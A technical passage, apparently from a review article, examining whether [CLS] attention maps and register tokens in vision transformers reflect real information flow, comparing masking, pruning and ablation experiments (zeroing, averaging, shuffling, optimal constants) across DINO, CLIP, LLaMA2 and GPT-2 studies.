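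The attention bias also matches the registers on almost every measure, although it has no storage for image content. Like the gated attention results, this suggests that much of the registers' contribution to these scores may not come from passing information between patches.

The model in the last row takes the opposite approach to the proposal. It keeps [CLS] throughout but gives it separate normalisation layers, and separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the network. [CLS] and the patches still exchange information through attention. Marouani and colleagues tried this because they had noticed that layer normalisation already separates the two kinds of token in ordinary models, bringing the cosine similarity between them close to zero or below just before attention. The scores suggest that patch features can improve while [CLS] becomes less like a patch, so good dense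 features aren't evidence that the patch integration assumption holds.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) computes the global output more directly from the patches. For each number in the output vector, the method selects K patches whose features change little under smoothing and averages their values. In a text-supervised model with 196 patches, averaging half of them gave an ImageNet accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 55.8% for a version that combined the patches using attention. The score for segmentation on VOC without task-specific training rose from 10.7 to 75.9.

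Tying the output to the patches therefore didn't reduce classification accuracy in this model. Counting how often the method selects each patch also gives a map that, by construction, correctly shows which final patch tokens enter the output. However, the test used a Base-sized model, and Lappe and Giese found no mismatch in the Base-sized DINOv2. It is still unknown whether the method would work as well in a model with a billion parameters.

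### Deleting the patches with the most attention

A more behavioural test is to remove highly attended patches from an image and check whether this hurts the model's performance more than removing other patches. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports an early version. It ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs by importance and measured the accuracy of a Base-sized vision transformer as they were gradually masked, first from most to least important and then in reverse. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as the share of masked pixels rises from 10% to 90%.

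| Ranking | Highest-ranked pixels removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer [CLS] attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| The paper's method, using gradients and relevance | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Masking the most attended regions first does far more damage than masking the least attended ones first, so the attention map clearly contains information about which parts of the image matter. But rollout does better in both masking orders, and the paper's own method does better still. *TensorLens* (2026) represents an entire transformer as one large attention-like operation. In its masking tests on another vision transformer, this fuller description also did better than methods that combined only the attention weights.

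The 2020 test has no random order for comparison. Relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network, can serve as a substitute because its two results are nearly equal, as they would be for an uninformative ranking. Compared with it, [CLS] attention is much better at identifying regions the model needs but only slightly better at identifying regions it doesn't need. The comparison is rough because scattered and clustered masks can affect a model differently even when neither follows a useful ranking.

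Shi and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. In a Base-sized model trained with labels, they ranked patches by a "patch score" and masked either the highest- or lowest-scoring ones in the input image. Masking more than half of the patches, highest scores first, didn't reduce ImageNet accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. Masking 70% of them, lowest scores first, reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

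The patch score is the cosine similarity between the final states of a patch and [CLS]. Shi and colleagues describe high-scoring patches as those that [CLS] attends to, but they didn't measure attention. Attention can differ considerably from this similarity because it compares a query with a key after layer normalisation. Marouani and colleagues found that normalisation greatly changes how similar [CLS] and the patches are. The masking result is therefore a good reason not to use similarity to identify which patches the model needs, but it doesn't contradict the 2020 result for attention.

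Shi and colleagues attribute the high scores to "lazy aggregation", in which the model spreads information about the main object into background patches and uses them to represent the whole image. In support, they limited how far information could travel in a small model by letting each patch attend only to others in its own window. The highest-scoring patch was then on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

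Registers didn't help with this problem. In the Base-sized model, the highest-scoring patch fell on the object 42.7% of the time without registers and 41.5% with them, even though the registers removed the high norms.

If lazy aggregation is right, masking a background patch is weak evidence about whether [CLS] uses its token. Masking changes the patch's pixels but leaves its token in the sequence, where it can still collect information about the object from other patches. A masked region even resembles the uniform background where Darcet and colleagues found most of the outlier tokens. Masking can therefore show which pixels the model needs without showing which tokens carry the information.

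Attention's high score in the 2020 test has the same limitation. [CLS] may attend to the object's patches in the last layer but get most of its information about the object from elsewhere, such as its own state in an earlier layer. Masking the object would then hurt the model, as the attention map predicts, even if [CLS] did not use those patches in the last layer.

### Pruning by attention

Pruning removes the tokens themselves, usually the patches that [CLS] attends to least, to reduce computation. This tests whether the most attended patches are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary, which requires deleting them. A fair test of the attention map also needs a baseline that removes the same number of patches at random, because photographs are so repetitive that almost any selection may do reasonably well.

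In Su, Zhang and Zhang's *Rényi Entropy* (2026), [CLS] attention fails this comparison badly when pruning starts early. They pruned a small vision transformer at layers 0, 3 and 6 and measured its ImageNet accuracy:

| Share of patches kept at each step | Chosen by [CLS] attention | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| 70% | 66.1% | 73.2% |

A poor choice at layer 0 isn't surprising, because the [CLS] query there is still the same for every image. Spreading the pruning over more layers helps. Their small model was 81.4% accurate without pruning. Its accuracy fell to 66.5% when they removed 24 patches in each of the first six layers, but only to 78.1% when they removed 12 in each of the twelve layers.

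Su and colleagues instead propose ranking patches by how much attention they receive from all tokens, with extra weight on the largest values. This method beats [CLS] attention by 4.9 points when pruning happens early, but by only 0.5 points when pruning covers every layer. [CLS] attention is evidently a much better guide once [CLS] has collected information. In early layers, using the [CLS] attention map to predict which patches will matter can be worse than having no guide.

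Most recent pruning research concerns models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision transformer turns the image into 576 patch tokens and passes them to a language model. Pruning methods often rank these tokens by the attention they receive from [CLS] in the vision transformer's next-to-last layer. *ACPruner* (2026) compared this ranking with rankings by attention from other patches, vector length and similarity to the average patch. With 77.8% of the tokens removed, [CLS] attention worked best, keeping 98.9% of the original performance.

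A figure of 98.9% sounds like strong support for the attention map, but methods that ignore attention also keep most of the performance. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, compare several methods on eight benchmarks:

| Method | Basis for choosing tokens | Performance kept with 128 tokens | With 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPruner | [CLS] attention | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| VisionZip | [CLS] attention, plus merging of tokens | 96.3% | 93.0% |
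| DivPrune | Variety among the features | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| DART | Variety among the features | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| LearnPruner | A small trained network, plus variety | 98.5% | 96.9% |

Choosing varied tokens without looking at attention works about as well as choosing the most attended ones, even though the two approaches select different tokens. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) measured the overlap between tokens chosen by [CLS] attention and tokens chosen for variety and relevance to the question, and describes the criteria as "globally inconsistent". If different selections preserve nearly the same performance, we can't use that performance to identify which patches the unpruned model was using.

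Takezoe and colleagues also used a separate segmentation model to find the foreground objects, then compared ways of choosing which tokens to keep for LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over five benchmarks, random tokens from the foreground did about as well as the most attended tokens from the whole image. Choosing the most attended tokens from only the foreground was consistently better than choosing them from the whole image, especially when few tokens were kept. Some of the most attended patches were therefore background patches that helped less than foreground patches would have.

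*Bifocal* (2026) links this waste to high-norm patches. Among an image's 576 patches, those with larger norms tend to get more attention from [CLS], and those with the largest norms are mostly in the background. *Bifocal* fits a straight line to this relationship and ranks each patch by how much more attention it gets than its norm predicts. More of the top eight patches then fall on the object the question is about. This correction is useful for pruning, but the raw map may still be accurate about [CLS], because background patches may hold global information that [CLS] reads, even if they are of little use to a language model that needs details of the object.

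That difference limits every result from LLaVA-style models. The tokens go to a language model after the vision transformer has finished, so pruning them can't affect what [CLS] computed. The results show whether patches with high [CLS] attention are useful to the language model, not whether [CLS] used them. Pruning inside a classifier, as Su and colleagues did, tests this more directly because the classifier's prediction depends on the patches [CLS] can still attend to.

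Poor pruning results can also have causes unrelated to the map. According to *When Attention Collapses* (2026), patches with similar features get increasingly similar attention in the deeper layers of a vision transformer. Selecting the top-ranked patches then keeps several near-copies of the same region, which together make a poor selection even though each may matter to [CLS].

Random selection can even outperform other pruning methods because the choice of tokens no longer matters. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) studied pruning inside the language model of such systems. In the first seven layers, most methods retained more information than random selection. By layer 14, random selection had overtaken all of them, and by layer 16 the image tokens all carried almost no information that the model still needed.

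All of these pruning methods rank patches against each other. They don't measure how much [CLS] takes from the patches as a group compared with registers or its own earlier state. A model like the giant DINOv2, in which the patches supply little of the last layer's output, could do well on a pruning test as long as its [CLS] attention put the patches in a sensible order.

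## What does each kind of ablation test?

Most tests of special tokens change something the token holds or sends, then measure the effect on the features or the model's answers. Unlike pruning, they leave the token in the sequence. Each such ablation requires choosing where to intervene and what to insert. In the same model, one combination of these choices can cause a collapse while another has no effect, because they test different claims.

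### Three places to intervene

A token can affect other tokens only through attention, via its key and value vectors. An experimenter can therefore change the value vector, the attention weights toward the token, or the token's whole state.

Zeroing a token's value vector removes that token's term from the attention output and leaves every attention weight in that layer unchanged, so it tests whether the token adds anything.

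Blocking attention to a token means setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax without rescaling the rest has the same effect as zeroing the token's value vector. Blocking attention to the token from all other tokens in every layer has the same effect on them as deleting it from the sequence.

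Zeroing the whole state changes the key as well as the value vector. In a DINO model, it doesn't even set them to zero. Layer normalisation turns a vector of zeros into its learned shift $\beta$, so the next layer computes

$$k = \beta W_K + b_K, \qquad v = \beta W_V + b_V$$

These vectors are the same for every image but generally aren't zero, and the model wasn't trained with them at a register's position.

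### What happens to the other tokens' weights

Suppose [CLS] attends to one sink and ten patches in a single head. The sink's logit (its score before the softmax) is 3, each patch's is 0, and the sink's value vector is zero. The sink gets $e^3/(e^3+10)$, or 67% of the attention. For simplicity, assume that zeroing the sink's state changes its logit to 0 and leaves its value vector at zero.

| Intervention on the sink | Its logit | Its share | Patches' total | Length of the head's output |
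|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 67% | 33% | 1 |
| Zero its value vector | 3 | 67% | 33% | 1 |
| Replace its state with a mean that preserves the key and value | 3 | 67% | 33% | 1 |
| Zero its whole state | 0 | 9% | 91% | 2.7 |
| Block attention to it | −∞ | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |

The sink contributed nothing to the head's output, but zeroing its state raises the patches' total attention weight from 33% to 91%, which makes the output vector about 2.7 times as long. Fesser and colleagues saw the same side effect when they blocked attention to null sinks.

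Zeroing a state can increase or reduce the attention a token gets, depending on the other logits, because a logit of zero isn't neutral. Only the differences between logits matter, so a sink at −1 and patches at −4 would produce the same 67%. Moving that sink's logit to 0 would raise its share to 85% and cut the head's output by more than half.

Parodi and colleagues changed the registers' states in the small DINO models and measured the resulting change in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical attention patterns. In the last layer of DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 when they zeroed the registers and 0.001 when they replaced them with their means. In DINOv2 with registers, the figures were 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence grew from layer to layer under zeroing, so some of it comes from earlier damage to the patches and not directly from the registers' keys.

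### What to insert

Besides zeros, there are four common replacements. Parodi and colleagues used three of them on whole register states, after every layer:

- The mean is the token's average state in that layer, which they calculated from 5,000 ImageNet images.
- Matched noise is random, but each entry has the same mean and variance as in natural states. It removes any pattern in how the entries vary together.
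- Another input's state is a real one from the wrong image. They shuffled register states among the images in a batch, separately in each layer.

The fourth is an optimised constant, which an algorithm chooses to do as little damage as possible.

The table shows what each pairing tests.

| Replacement | Whole state | Value vector only | Attention weights toward the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Presence dependence, mixed with damage from an unnatural state | Whether the token adds anything | Presence dependence, mixed with damage from extra weight on other tokens |
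| Mean | Content dependence | Content dependence, through the value vector only | Whether the model needs this image's amounts of attention |
| Matched noise | Content dependence, including patterns across entries | The same, through the value vector only | The same, if the noisy weights stay positive and sum to one |
| Another input's | Content dependence | Content dependence, through the value vector only | Whether the model needs this image's amounts of attention |
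| Optimised constant | Content dependence, with the least side damage | The same, through the value vector only | Whether any fixed amounts of attention would do |

None of these pairings tests the first of the four claims, that other tokens attend to the token, because the intact model's attention weights already measure this. The last column is weaker evidence about the token than the other two, since attention weights also depend on the queries of the tokens attending to it and on every other token's key. A broadcast sink that supplies the same vector for every image could pass all four value-vector tests for content and still matter because patches take varying amounts from it.

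Evidence for presence dependence requires two results. The model must do worse when a token's values are set to zero, and it must do about as well as before when they are replaced with typical values from elsewhere.

Replacing a token's state with a mean or a swapped state also doesn't remove everything the token holds. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these replacements delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant across them. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe swapping internal states between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. The swap can reveal which parts of a language model distinguish the two people, but not which parts recognise a political leader, because the model needs those for both prompts. Likewise, swapping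 registers between two photographs of dogs can't show whether the model needs the registers to indicate a dog.

### Four numbers in a language model

The largest gap between the effects of zeroing and averaging appears in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines single entries in a token's state that are thousands of times larger than the typical entry. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, each layer's output contains at most four of these large entries. They occur at the same two positions in the state, for the first token and for the first full stop or line break. These tokens also attract most of the attention in later layers.

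Sun and colleagues changed only these numbers, once, in the layer where they first appear. They then measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests without task-specific training. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model and change | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
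|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing a handful of massive activations reduces the models to the level of guessing, which is about 40% on these tests. Setting the same activations to their means has no measurable effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed but essential bias terms.

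The mean test gives convincing evidence about content, though partly because there was little content to remove. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its mean typically changes it by about 5%.

The zero test is harder to interpret. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary activations and found no loss of performance. But zeroing an ordinary activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing the largest one changes it by more than 2,500. The control rules out the possibility that zeroing any few activations is harmful, but it doesn't show whether zeroing the largest ones hurts performance because it removes something useful or because the change is so large.

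The shock may come from normalisation. LLaMA2 divides each state by the root mean square of its entries. When two of the 4,096 entries are near 2,557 and −1,507, the divisor is about 46, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Zeroing the two large entries makes the divisor far smaller, so every other entry of the normalised state becomes many times larger. The token's key and value vectors then depend on entries that normalisation had previously brought close to zero.

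Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the large CLIP vision model by changing the two largest activations at layer 13. Setting them to zero significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their means had a negligible effect. They reached a similar conclusion about DINOv2's registers by fixing the registers to their means.

A training experiment supports the view that these activations serve as biases. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model with an extra learned key and value vector in every head, similar to the attention bias Marouani and colleagues later used in vision models. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Adding a dedicated sink token did not eliminate the massive activations.

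### States the model never produces

During training, each layer receives only the states that earlier layers produce. If an experimenter inserts something else, the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Hase, Xie and Bansal discussed this out-of-distribution problem in 2021 for methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that the problem affects any intervention that gives a layer unfamiliar input, including ablation.

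One study examined activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In one task, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The study disrupted the second "John" in two ways, either by adding strong random noise to its input vector or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

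Certain heads copy the right name to the output. In undisturbed sentences, they give 0.58 of their attention to that name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, these heads behaved normally with the roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally steer the copying heads fully recovered the original answer after the swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after the noise (0.49). The noise evidently disrupted more than the information about who gave the book.

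Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swaps between similar inputs where possible. Their finding doesn't count directly against the matched noise in the DINO experiments. Zhang and Nanda added noise with three times the normal spread to the input, whereas Parodi and colleagues kept the usual mean and variance of each entry.

Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend swapping states over zeroing or averaging them. They point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and describe the mean as only slightly more principled. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) likewise favors swaps, citing an argument that zeros and means are too far from states a model can produce. For example, if a token's state is (1, 0) for half of all images and (−1, 0) for the other half, its mean is (0, 0), so mean-substitution would be the same as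 zero-ablation.

Even swaps can create unfamiliar combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a state of two numbers that always lies within a circle of radius r. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. When Parodi and colleagues shuffle registers separately in each layer, every inserted state is real, but the sequence of states across layers, or their combination with the current image's patches, may never occur naturally.

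Grant and colleagues don't treat every departure from natural states as a problem. It is harmless if the later computation ignores it, meaning that adding the change $v$ leaves the output as it was for every natural state $x$:

$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x)$$

A departure from a model's natural activations is called pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. An intervention could then produce the expected result through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested. One that cancels out by the final layer doesn't affect conclusions about the output, but it may mislead someone studying the layers in between.

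*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that the closeness of the new state to natural ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention could be trusted. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell which interventions produced the intended answer only through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying these cases in every model. On the other task, it was little better than chance.

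It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their natural range, but this check can miss cases in which each unit looks normal and the combination doesn't. Liu and Chen also studied interventions meant to change an answer, whereas ablations test whether performance survives. In DINO, a replacement state's similarity to natural register states doesn't prove that the model processes it normally.

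### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the effect of whatever the replacement inserts, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or push later layers into incoherent states. Only deletion shows how much the model relied on the component's information.

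To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. If $M(X)$ is the original model's output for input $X$, $M(X, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The constant $a^*$ is found by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent. In principle, no replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage. Zeros and means are constants, so they can't do less damage than the best constant. A state from a random other input does damage equal to an average over many possible constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

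Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs, using the same name-completion task as Zhang and Nanda. The middle column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of each method's damage, for the median component. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful swap, in which the two sentences differ only in the names.

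| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage, as a share | Rank correlation with the careful swap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| State from a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing was avoidable without giving the model any information about the input. Zeroing also gave the least reliable ranking, so its results can't be corrected just by scaling them down.

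Random swaps did more damage than mean replacement, even though they insert real states, because a state from another input carries false information about the current one. A drop after shuffling can therefore overstate how much the model depends on the content. If shuffling causes no drop, that is strong evidence against content dependence, because shuffling both removes the right information and adds wrong information.

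Optimal ablation measures content dependence and can miss presence dependence completely. If a register adds the same essential vector to every image, the optimal constant will supply that vector, and the measured importance will be zero. The massive activations in LLaMA2 are close to this case. Optimal ablation also adds little when mean-substitution is already harmless, because the optimal constant can't do more damage than the mean on the measure it is chosen to minimise.

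The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the heads and MLPs that language models use for six tasks. With one of their two methods for finding these components, zeroing one task's components hurt another task about as much as zeroing that task's own. Their conclusions held when they used means instead of zeros. Both sides of their comparison were ablations of similar sets of components, so damage from unnatural states may have affected both. In an experiment that compares zeroed registers with an intact model, such damage could affect only the ablated side.

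### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also understate a token's role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in GPT-2, which do little in the name-completion task until a researcher disables one of the heads that copy the name, and then replace part of its contribution. They also cite McGrath and colleagues on this self-repair, or "Hydra effect", in which later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit and later heads restore 1.4, ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 0.6.

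Because of self-repair, a model can use a token without needing it. If [CLS] normally gets some information from the registers but can get it from the patches when the registers are wrong, the registers contribute to the model's normal computation even though the model doesn't depend on their content. Functional routing is a claim about normal computation, so an unchanged score after shuffling doesn't fully refute it.

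The number of layers an experimenter changes matters because a register altered in one layer can collect the missing information from the patches again in the next. Parodi and colleagues prevent this by replacing the registers after every layer, although [CLS] and the patches can still compensate. Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in LLaMA2 only once, and later layers evidently couldn't repair the damage.

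Accuracy can hide the partial effects that remain after compensation, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures to detect them. They also describe path patching, which sends the replacement state to only one chosen later component and the original state to everything else. For a register, this could mean changing only what [CLS] receives from it in one layer and measuring the immediate change in [CLS], before later layers can compensate.

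## What happens when registers are zeroed, averaged or swapped between images?

Sun and colleagues fixed the massive activations in language models to their averages, then did the same to whole registers in DINOv2. They ran 10,000 ImageNet training images through each of the four model sizes and recorded every register's average state after every layer. They then measured the models' ImageNet accuracy with all the registers held at those averages in every layer.

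| DINOv2 with registers | S | B | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| All registers fixed to their means | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

A register can pass on information about an image only in two steps. It has to collect the information in one layer, and other tokens have to read it in a later one. The replacement comes between these steps, so it overwrites whatever a register has collected before another token can use it. Every token then receives

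$$o_i = \sum_{j \notin R} a_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_{r \in R} a_{ir}\, \bar{v}_r$$

in each head, where $R$ is the set of registers and $\bar{v}_r$ is a value vector that no longer depends on the image. The registers' keys are constant too. This makes the altered model equivalent to one with fixed attention biases, and Sun and colleagues conclude that registers act as learned biases. The image can still affect the weights $a_{ir}$, though, because they depend on the attending token's query.

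Lappe and Giese's experiment left open whether the registers supply [CLS] with information about the image. If they do, the giant model doesn't need that information for classification, since its accuracy stayed at 87.0% with constant registers.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that classification doesn't depend on what the registers contain. They didn't zero the registers or test dense tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on the registers being present, or whether the patch features depend on them.

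### Four replacements, four tasks

Parodi and colleagues tested both. They used the small and base sizes of DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. After every layer, they overwrote all the register states with zeros, means, matched noise or register states from other images in the batch. They used the final features for four tasks:

- Classification: a linear probe reads [CLS], with 40,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.
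- Retrieval: given one altered view of a photograph (cropped, recoloured and sometimes flipped), find the other view of it among 2,000 photographs.
- Correspondence: match patches between two such views. A match is correct if it lands within one patch of the true position.
- Segmentation: a linear probe assigns each patch to one of 21 classes in Pascal VOC 2012.

These are the results for the small models. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the altered and original patch features. Each cell shows DINOv2 with registers first, then DINOv3.

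| Registers | Classification | Segmentation | Correspondence | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3%, 62.0% | 71.3, 78.5 | 69.1%, 78.9% | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4%, 25.4% | 61.7, 47.6 | 64.3%, 57.8% | 0.605, 0.584 |
| Means | 67.0%, 62.1% | 71.6, 78.6 | 68.8%, 78.8% | 0.959, 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 67.0%, 62.0% | 71.5, 78.6 | 68.7%, 78.7% | 0.955, 0.998 |
| Shuffled | 67.8%, 62.0% | 71.2, 78.6 | 68.5%, 78.6% | 0.952, 0.998 |

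Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's performance by 36.6 points in classification and 30.9 in segmentation. None of the other replacements lowered either model's performance by more than 0.6 points on any task. DINOv3 works about as well with registers from other images, but someone who had run only the zeroing experiment would have concluded that it can't work without the information in its own.

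The base models gave the same pattern:

| Registers | Classification | Segmentation | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.5%, 73.3% | 72.3, 83.4 | 71.2%, 77.1% |
| Zeros | 55.2%, 36.8% | 64.1, 59.6 | 63.3%, 61.3% |
| Means | 74.5%, 73.4% | 72.7, 83.3 | 70.4%, 76.6% |
| Matched noise | 74.3%, 73.4% | 72.6, 83.4 | 70.4%, 76.5% |
| Shuffled | 74.7%, 73.4% | 72.3, 83.4 | 70.5%, 76.8% |

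This is the clearest case of presence dependence in the DINO models. The models need register-like activations in those positions, but it hardly matters whether the activations come from the current image.

Correspondence scores fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points in all twelve comparisons between an intact model and one whose registers were replaced with means, noise or shuffled registers. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same models. But classification and segmentation scores rose in some comparisons and fell in others, so the consistent fall in correspondence could be a small real effect. Zeroing the registers lowered correspondence by 4.8 to 21.1 points.

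The classification test also can't detect very small effects. With 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for DINOv3's 36.6-point drop is 34.8 to 38.3 points. The experiment rules out a loss of several points from replacing register content, but it probably can't rule out a loss of half a point.

The scores aren't suitable for comparing models. The classification probe had only about 40 training images per class, and with it the small DINOv2 did better without registers (73.2%) than with them (67.3%). Baxevanakis and colleagues used the official classifiers for the same two models and found a slight advantage for registers (81.65% compared with 81.15%). Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion about content with accuracies above 80%, so it doesn't depend only on the weaker probe.

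### Two controls

To test whether zeroing any four tokens would do this much damage, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens, using five random seeds. Classification accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the base models.

The models are therefore especially sensitive to zeros in the register positions. But this control, like the one for massive activations in LLaMA2, matches only the number of items changed. An average patch gets far less attention than an average register, so changing the patch's key and value vectors disturbs the other tokens less. The control doesn't show that registers hold more important information than patches.

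The other control replaced [CLS] with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and the same as after zeroing. Parodi and colleagues take this to show that [CLS] holds image-specific content and that only registers tolerate replacement.

[CLS] does hold image-specific content, but this result was guaranteed. The probe reads the final state of [CLS], which the replacement makes identical for every image, so no probe could beat chance. A probe that read averaged registers would fail in the same way. The control confirms that the replacement worked, but it isn't a fair comparison with registers, because the classifier never reads their final states. A fair comparison would replace [CLS] with its mean and test whether the patches still work.

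### A conflicting result

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, seem to find much greater dependence on what registers contain. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's state into a few active features from a large set and then rebuild the state from them. In layer 8 of the small DINOv2 with registers, they switched off the registers' five most active features and inserted the rebuilt states. The similarity between the model's altered and original representations dropped by 48.17%. The same procedure on high-norm patch tokens in the model without registers produced a drop of 0.31%.

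Varma and colleagues interpret this as a large difference in functional importance. But switching off the registers' five *least* active features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so the loss of particular features can't explain most of the drop. The rebuilding is a more likely cause. The autoencoder trained on registers reproduced their states with a cosine similarity of only about 0.63, so the model received badly distorted registers in both cases. Inserting rebuilt states with no features switched off would show how much damage rebuilding does, but they don't report this test.

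The comparison with high-norm patches is also doubtful. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, a proportion that comes from the giant model. According to Baxevanakis and colleagues, the small DINOv2 has no real outliers, so the selected patches were probably ordinary ones with norms at the upper end of the normal range.

Another experiment by Varma and colleagues is harder to explain away. They replaced registers with means one at a time. Similarity hardly changed after the first replacement but fell sharply after the second, either to about 0.50 or by about 0.50 (it is unclear which). Yet when Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers in every layer of the same model, patch similarity was still 0.959.

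Parodi and colleagues calculated a mean for each layer, while Varma and colleagues don't explain how they calculated theirs, so the two groups may have used different means. Pooling the four registers into one average could produce a state unlike any of them. If one register has an entry of 100 and the other three have 0 there, the pooled mean gives all four 25. This explanation is only a guess, but it's hard to treat the collapse as evidence of content dependence without knowing which mean was used.

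Varma and colleagues noticed that the same few autoencoder features became active after the collapse regardless of the image, and suggest that registers have a general stabilising function. This explanation is much closer to presence dependence than their headline figure of 48% implies. They didn't measure accuracy on any task.

### What can be read from registers

Registers contain information about the image. In a model that Darcet and colleagues trained with a single register, linear probes identified aircraft types with 71.1% accuracy from the register, 14.5% from an ordinary patch and 85.2% from [CLS]. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet for DINOv2-L, with 83.1% for a register, 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image and 85.6% for [CLS].

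A register can hold this much information even though swapping it between images does almost no harm, because the other tokens may not use that information. Suppose a register's normalised state has two entries. The first is always 10, and the second is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A probe on the second entry is always right. If the key and value matrices use only the first entry, every token that attends to the register receives the same vector for cats and dogs. Swapping the register between a cat image and a dog image then changes nothing, while replacing its state with zeros removes the constant vector that the other tokens normally receive.

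A register could easily collect information that no other token needs. All tokens in a layer share the same query, key and value matrices, so a register that attends to the patches will receive much the same kind of information as [CLS], even if training doesn't directly reward this.

The information could also be redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on different combinations of the final tokens from DINOv2 with registers:

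| The classifier reads | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and the average patch | 82.28% | 85.07% | 86.62% |
| [CLS], the average patch and the registers | 82.12% | 84.92% | 86.74% |
| The average patch and the registers | 81.60% | 83.44% | 86.58% |

Adding registers made almost no difference, so most of the information they hold about these classes is available elsewhere. We can't tell from the third row how well registers can substitute for [CLS], because there is no score for the average patch alone.

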